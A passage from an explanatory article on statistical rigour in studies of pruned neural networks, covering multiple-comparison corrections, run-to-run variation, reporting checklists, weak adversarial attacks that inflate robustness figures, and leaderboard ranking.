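| Bonferroni | 1 |

Holm's method suits a paper claiming that one pruning method is more robust than particular others, because a single false claim would matter. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a broad search whose findings will be tested again. With either method, the author must count every comparison they ran, including those left out of the paper.

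Correcting for multiple comparisons also limits which tests are usable. With ten pairs, the smallest possible p-value for the Wilcoxon or sign test is 0.002, so neither test can give a significant result after a Bonferroni correction for more than 25 comparisons. A t-test doesn't have this limit, but at such small p-values it depends heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

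Bouthillier and colleagues point out that corrections for multiple comparisons become very strict when many methods are compared. For comparisons across several datasets, they cite advice to use the Wilcoxon test with one difference per dataset, but note that machine-learning papers often cover only three to five datasets. With so few, they suggest instead accepting a method only if it improves on every dataset after a correction for multiple comparisons.

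### A thousand tests on thirty networks

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each pruning level, from random initial weights, to examine whether pruning harms some of the 1,000 classes more than others. For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then compared the pruned and unpruned populations with Welch's test. This test was appropriate because pruning took place during training, so pruned and unpruned networks could not be paired by a shared dense network.

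They counted a class as affected if its p-value was 0.05 or less. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would meet that criterion by chance if pruning affected all classes equally. The last column shows what share of the affected classes these 50 would make up:

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Affected classes | Share that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 74% |
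| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 29% |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 13% |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 8% |
| None removed, weights stored with 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 86% |

The uneven effect is beyond doubt at 90% pruning, even though overall accuracy fell only four points from 76.68%. There is little evidence of it at 30%, where the count is similar to that for 16-bit storage, which only rounds the weights and barely changes overall accuracy.

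Hooker and colleagues also found the most common prediction for each image among the 30 networks and counted the images for which it changed. There were 5,136 such images at 90% pruning, 1,819 at 30% pruning, and 2,019 with 16-bit storage. Rounding the weights to 16 bits should change very few predictions, so most of those 2,019 changes probably reflect differences between separately trained groups of networks. The 16-bit networks thus provide a rough null comparison, and by that standard the changes at 30% pruning could all be noise.

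The study measured accuracy on each class of ordinary images, not adversarial ones. The same design would work for robustness, for example to find classes that become easier to attack after pruning, but the analysis would need to correct for the number of classes tested.

### Rankings that change when repeated

Rankings of several methods are usually less reliable than the largest difference among them. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues, August 2026) is unusual in reporting results from repeated runs. It covers language models made up of many subnetworks, called experts, with a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. To decide which experts to delete, the team briefly trained a small add-on to the router and kept the experts whose router weights changed most. They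 compared add-ons of sizes 2, 4, 8 and 16 and measured the pruned models' accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

Three of the four sizes were run twice at four levels of pruning. The twelve pairs of results differed by 0.76 points on average and by 2.24 at most. Size 16 was best and size 2 worst in both runs at every level. But the order of sizes 4 and 8 was less stable. With three experts removed from each layer, size 4 scored 32.35% in one run and 30.11% in the other, while size 8 scored 31.37% in its only run, so which of the two ranks higher depends on which run of size 4 is used.

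Janati and colleagues treat 2.2 points as the smallest difference that a single comparison can detect, which is sensible. If results from single runs are normally distributed, an average gap of 0.76 points between repeats implies a standard deviation of about 0.67 points, and two single runs would have to differ by about 1.9 points to be significantly different. But the four results from each run all depend on the same ranking of experts, so the twelve pairs contain only three independent repeats, and both thresholds are rough.

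The same overlap weakens the paper's evidence that larger add-ons work better. In the main results, accuracy rises with each of the three increases in size at all four levels of pruning, and the paper stresses that all twelve comparisons agree. But these comparisons come from only four runs, one per size, and chance alone would put four runs in order of size one time in 24. The 5.3-point gap between the smallest and largest sizes is stronger evidence, because it is more than twice the largest difference between repeats.

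When several methods have similar results, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting the best one and all those not significantly worse than it. Robustness studies need particular care in the region where accuracy drops steeply. In one setting there, Blalock and colleagues found that two seeds of the same pruning method gave clean accuracies of 88% and 61%, a gap large enough to move a method from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

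## Writing up the result and checking someone else's

A good write-up of ten runs lets readers see which claim the runs support and recalculate the summary. This usually takes a paragraph and a small data file.

### What to report

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Steps that each run re-drew | Ten prunings of one dense network support a narrower claim than one pruning of each of ten networks. |
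| Runs started and runs finished | Eight good results from ten starts are worse than eight from eight. |
| Treatment of failed runs | Dropping a collapsed run hides a risk to users. Repeating a run after a power failure, with the same seed, hides nothing. |
| Summary used, and the reason for it | An author who tries several summaries can pick the most flattering. |
| Spread and interval, with definitions | For ten runs, a standard deviation is 3.2 times as large as a standard error, and both often appear as ±. |
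| Number of test inputs, and how the author picked them | They determine the sampling error that all runs share. |
| Attack, budget, steps, step size and restarts | Readers need them to judge whether a stronger attack would lower the result. |
| How the author chose checkpoints (saved versions of a network) and seeds | Choosing them by their test scores makes the result too high. |
| The result of every run, as data | Readers can calculate other summaries, pair the runs or combine them with their own. |

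The data file needs one row per run, with the seed, the dense network used, the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy under each attack. Authors can also record whether each image was still classified correctly under attack. This lets others compare methods image by image, and for ten runs on 10,000 images it adds only 100,000 zeros and ones.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends releasing the same trained model that was evaluated, because comparisons with any other model may not match the paper. Ten runs produce ten such models, and an author who releases only one should state which run it came from and why they chose it.

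### A bare statement and a full one

A typical caption reads, "The curve shows the median of ten rounds." Here is a fuller version for one sparsity level. It uses the invented results from the earlier sections that include one collapsed run, and its other details are also invented.

> Median robust accuracy at 70% sparsity was 44.8% over ten runs. Each run trained a new dense network on CIFAR-10, then pruned and fine-tuned it once, with a new seed (1 to 10) for all random choices. Eleven runs started and ten finished, because a power failure stopped run 4, which was started again with the same seed. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and both AutoAttack and PGD (50 steps of 2/255, 10 restarts) fail at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Every run was evaluated on the same 1,000 test images, chosen at random before the first run, using the weights from the end of fine-tuning.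 The 97.9% confidence interval for the median, based on ranks, is 41.2% to 46.1%. Single runs ranged from 12.3% to 46.5%. The lowest result came from run 7, which collapsed during fine-tuning and is included in all figures. The study plan specified the median because runs had collapsed in a pilot. The mean is 41.4% and the standard deviation is 10.3 points. The file runs.csv lists every result.

Readers of the second version know that the claim covers a method on one architecture and dataset, and that one run in ten failed. If space is short, the median, interval and range can stay in the caption and the rest can go in an appendix.

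### What conferences and the field ask for

The checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has one question on error bars and statistical significance. Authors may answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. Reporting only the median of ten rounds, with no measure of spread, would not justify a yes. Authors should state which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them and under what assumptions, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. For skewed results, they should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

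NeurIPS prefers "2-sigma" error bars to a claimed 96% confidence interval when authors haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed. This advice is imprecise for small studies, because even with normally distributed results, two standard errors on each side of the mean cover the true value only 92% of the time with ten runs and 88% with five. Authors should therefore always give the number of runs beside the error bar.

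Under the checklist, authors should also discuss the scope of their claims if they made only a few runs. They should report the compute for each run and for the whole project, and disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed attempts.

The checklist has no question about the exact number of runs. A reproducibility checklist hosted by McGill University includes that number, along with an average and a measure of variation. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), for research on language, includes the number of runs, the criterion for choosing among configurations, and the validation result for each test result. The validation result helps readers check that the authors didn't choose a configuration by its test score.

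The guidance by Carlini and colleagues is the older standard in research on adversarial examples. Its checklist covers the attacker's goals and knowledge, clean accuracy, attack settings, basic checks that the attack works, and the release of code and models. It has no item on repeated training or error bars. It mentions that at least ten random starting points have proved effective, but these are for restarting the attack, not for retraining the network.

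Carlini and colleagues intended to keep updating the document, but the published text is dated 18 February 2019. Three of its contributors returned to the subject in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. The team defeated 13 published defences that their developers had already tried to test with adaptive attacks.

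### A narrow spread is no sign of a strong attack

The field had good reason to worry about attacks first. A weak attack misses adversarial examples in every run, so all the results are too high and averaging them doesn't help. If the attack overstates robust accuracy by b points on average and single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of the mean of n runs is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

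With a bias of 10 points and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point, the root-mean-square error is 10.05 points for one run and 10.005 for the mean of ten. The ten results would lie close together and look very reliable despite the bias.

Overestimates can be much larger than that. Croce and colleagues describe a network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and running its Square Attack component from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. Repeating the original test on ten newly trained copies could easily have produced ten results near 52%.

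Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should rarely succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. When it does, the gradient-based attacks probably failed because they couldn't get useful gradients, not because the network is robust. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several other checks. Doubling the number of attack steps should not lower robust accuracy any further, a larger perturbation budget should lower it, and an unlimited budget should bring it to zero. Many of these checks need only one network per method, so they take less compute than more training runs. Carlini and colleagues also warn against using FGSM as the only attack. Meng and colleagues used only FGSM in their pruning study, so readers would learn more from a PGD test than from another ten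 rounds.

The bias can also differ between methods, so comparing them doesn't always cancel it. At 90% sparsity on one CIFAR-10 architecture, the published PGD results for two pruning methods, FlyingBird and TwinRep, were 50.97% and 49.30%. When Piras and colleagues pruned new networks and used AutoAttack, they got 46.49% and 42.93%. The gap grew from 1.7 to 3.6 points, although the new training runs may account for some of the change.

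### Reading a paper that reports only a median

A missing spread is so common, as the survey by Le and Cao found, that it doesn't suggest the authors are hiding something. These questions help a reader decide how much weight a median can bear:

1. Did each run start from a new dense network? If the paper doesn't specify this, the safest assumption is that the result applies to one network.
2. Does the median include every run that started? Two discarded failures out of twelve would matter to anyone who plans to use the method.
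3. Would a stronger attack change the result? If the authors used only FGSM, or PGD with a few steps, the true robustness may be far lower.
4. Is the claimed effect large compared with the variation in similar experiments? A one-point gain could be convincing for adversarially trained networks that vary by 0.2 points, but not for ordinary networks that vary by two.
5. Did the rival methods get the same number of runs, tuning and attack restarts?

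A median alone doesn't show the spread, but papers often include other figures that you can use to estimate it. The first two estimates in this table assume that the results are roughly normally distributed.

| What the paper gives | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of ten runs | standard deviation ≈ range ÷ 3.1 (÷ 3.5 for fifteen runs) |
| Quartiles | standard deviation ≈ distance between them ÷ 1.35 |
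| Standard error of the mean of n runs | standard deviation = standard error × √n |
| 95% t-interval for the mean of ten runs | standard deviation = half the interval's width × 1.4 |
| Both the mean and the median | standard deviation is at least the distance between them |
| Compute per run and for the whole project | rough upper limit on the number of runs |

Readers can also check a reported accuracy against the number of test images. With 1,000 images, each run's accuracy is a multiple of 0.1%, and a median of ten runs is a multiple of 0.05%. A reported median of 44.83% is therefore impossible, though it could be the mean of ten runs.

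Results at neighbouring sparsities can also hint at the noise. Piras and colleagues tested FlyingBird, which prunes during training, on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. One architecture had a robust accuracy of 39.81% with 90% of its weights removed, 47.43% with 95% removed and 41.80% with 99% removed. More pruning might help a little, but a rise of 7.6 points followed by a fall of 5.6 suggests that at least one of the three networks trained unusually well or badly. The team had to adapt the method's code to this dataset, so unsuitable settings are another possible cause.

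If these clues aren't enough, the reader can ask the authors for the individual results or repeat a few runs with their code.

### Leaderboards rank networks

A leaderboard usually lists one trained network per entry. The RobustBench website gives each model's best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any accepted attack has produced. Croce and colleagues require entrants to share their trained weights, then run AutoAttack on them. This process helps readers find a robust network to download and protects against evaluations that use weak attacks, but it doesn't show how well the training method would work with another seed.

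Entrants can also train several networks and submit the best. Two of the standard deviations given earlier for adversarial training were 0.22 and 0.83 points. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten networks exceeds the mean by an average of 0.3 points with the smaller standard deviation and 1.3 points with the larger. The top two entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 were 0.69 points apart. Entries may also differ in architecture and training data. The networks in first and third place at that time came from the same paper, and only the first used extra data.

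The pruning benchmark by Piras and colleagues is closer to a comparison of methods, because the team pruned the networks itself on common architectures. The team found usable code for 11 of the 26 methods it surveyed and made 168 networks, one for each combination of method, dataset, architecture and sparsity. With only one network per combination, a small gap between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. For example, on one architecture at 90% sparsity, the second and third methods score 45.40% and 45.35%.

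The benchmark team's CIFAR-10 results differed from the published ones by about 5 points for one method and 15 for another. The team invited the developers to send the networks from their papers. That is fair to the developers, but the benchmark would then compare some networks that their developers selected with others that the team trained once. The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird near the standard 8/255, and HYDRA at larger ones.

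A leaderboard could rank methods if it required each entry to include, say, five networks trained from seeds that the organisers choose, and displayed all five results. Evaluation would take five times as much compute.

### Two explanations of uncertainty

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modify networks that have already had adversarial training. Their method keeps all the weights but replaces any internal signal close to its average value with that average, so that an attacker can't exploit small variations. They argue that working on finished networks removes the randomness of training, and that the attack results show "negligible variability".

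Variation between repeated attacks is the right comparison for a claim about a particular network. The method raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, a gain about 70 times as large as the variation Croce and colleagues found between repeated attacks. For a claim about the method in general, variation between networks also matters, even if someone else trained them. The paper reports gains of 2.11, 2.56 and 2.31 points on three other leading networks, and the four gains together support a general claim better than repeated attacks on one network would.

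Bias is a bigger concern here. The modification blocks gradients wherever a signal is close to its average, which can make gradient-based attacks fail. AutoAttack includes Square Attack as a partial safeguard, but consistent results could still overestimate robustness. The team also tried several strengths of the modification and kept the most robust one that preserved clean accuracy. If they used the test images to choose it, the gains are slightly too large.

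In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) are more cautious. They trained four small architectures on seven medical image datasets, with 50 images per class and five seeds, and attacked the trained models with FGSM and PGD. They report means and standard deviations but warn readers not to treat these as "formal uncertainty quantification", and they leave significance tests to future work.

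The warning is sensible, but the reported figures are more useful than it implies. If the five results behind each mean are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations to either side of the mean. This interval reflects only the variation caused by whatever the seeds changed, and the description of the training protocol doesn't specify whether a new seed also selected new training images.

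The overall ranking needs more caution than the individual means. On clean images, the paper's preferred architecture had an average rank of 1.57 across the seven datasets, compared with 1.71 for the runner-up. The ranks add up to 11 and 12, so the order would reverse if the two architectures swapped neighbouring ranks on one dataset where the preferred one was ahead.

### When repeated runs cost too much

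The usual objection to repeated runs is that they take too much compute. The NeurIPS (2022) checklist and the 2026 version both give this as an example of a proper justification for omitting error bars. Ten AutoAttack evaluations like the twelve-hour one mentioned earlier, for example, would take about five days on the same hardware, plus training time. Repeating the whole benchmark by Piras and colleagues ten times would mean producing 1,680 networks.

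Authors can answer yes on the NeurIPS checklist by repeating only the comparison behind their main claim. In a large benchmark with 168 combinations, they could choose ten at random and run each once more, which adds about 6% more networks. If the spread is similar across combinations, the ten pairs give an estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value should lie between 0.7 and 1.75 times that estimate. Readers could then use the estimate to judge all the small gaps in the tables, but not the risk of rare collapses.

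Some studies can run each method only once. Their authors can still say so and limit their conclusions to large differences. Two single runs must differ by about 2.8 standard deviations to be significantly different, and the standard deviation can come from similar published work. High cost is a good reason to make few runs, but it doesn't make a one-point difference between two single runs more convincing.

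Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, objects to the NeurIPS rules on error bars. He traces them from a one-line question in 2021 to a long paragraph of instructions in 2024, which the 2026 version keeps almost unchanged. He argues that nobody has shown that the instructions improve papers, and finds it absurd that authors must explain their normal approximations but need not release code. He does accept that it is worth checking whether a randomised method's results are stable or vary wildly.

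Recht is right that a correctly labelled error bar adds little if readers can't examine the results behind it. His argument is weaker for pruning studies, where the main finding is often a difference of a point or two between averages. He also argues that a machine's success on even one hard test question is interesting in itself, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a single pruned network that scores one point higher. In *Metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025), he supports only one mandate, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. Publishing the result and weights of every run would satisfy that mandate and let readers calculate whichever error bars they trust.
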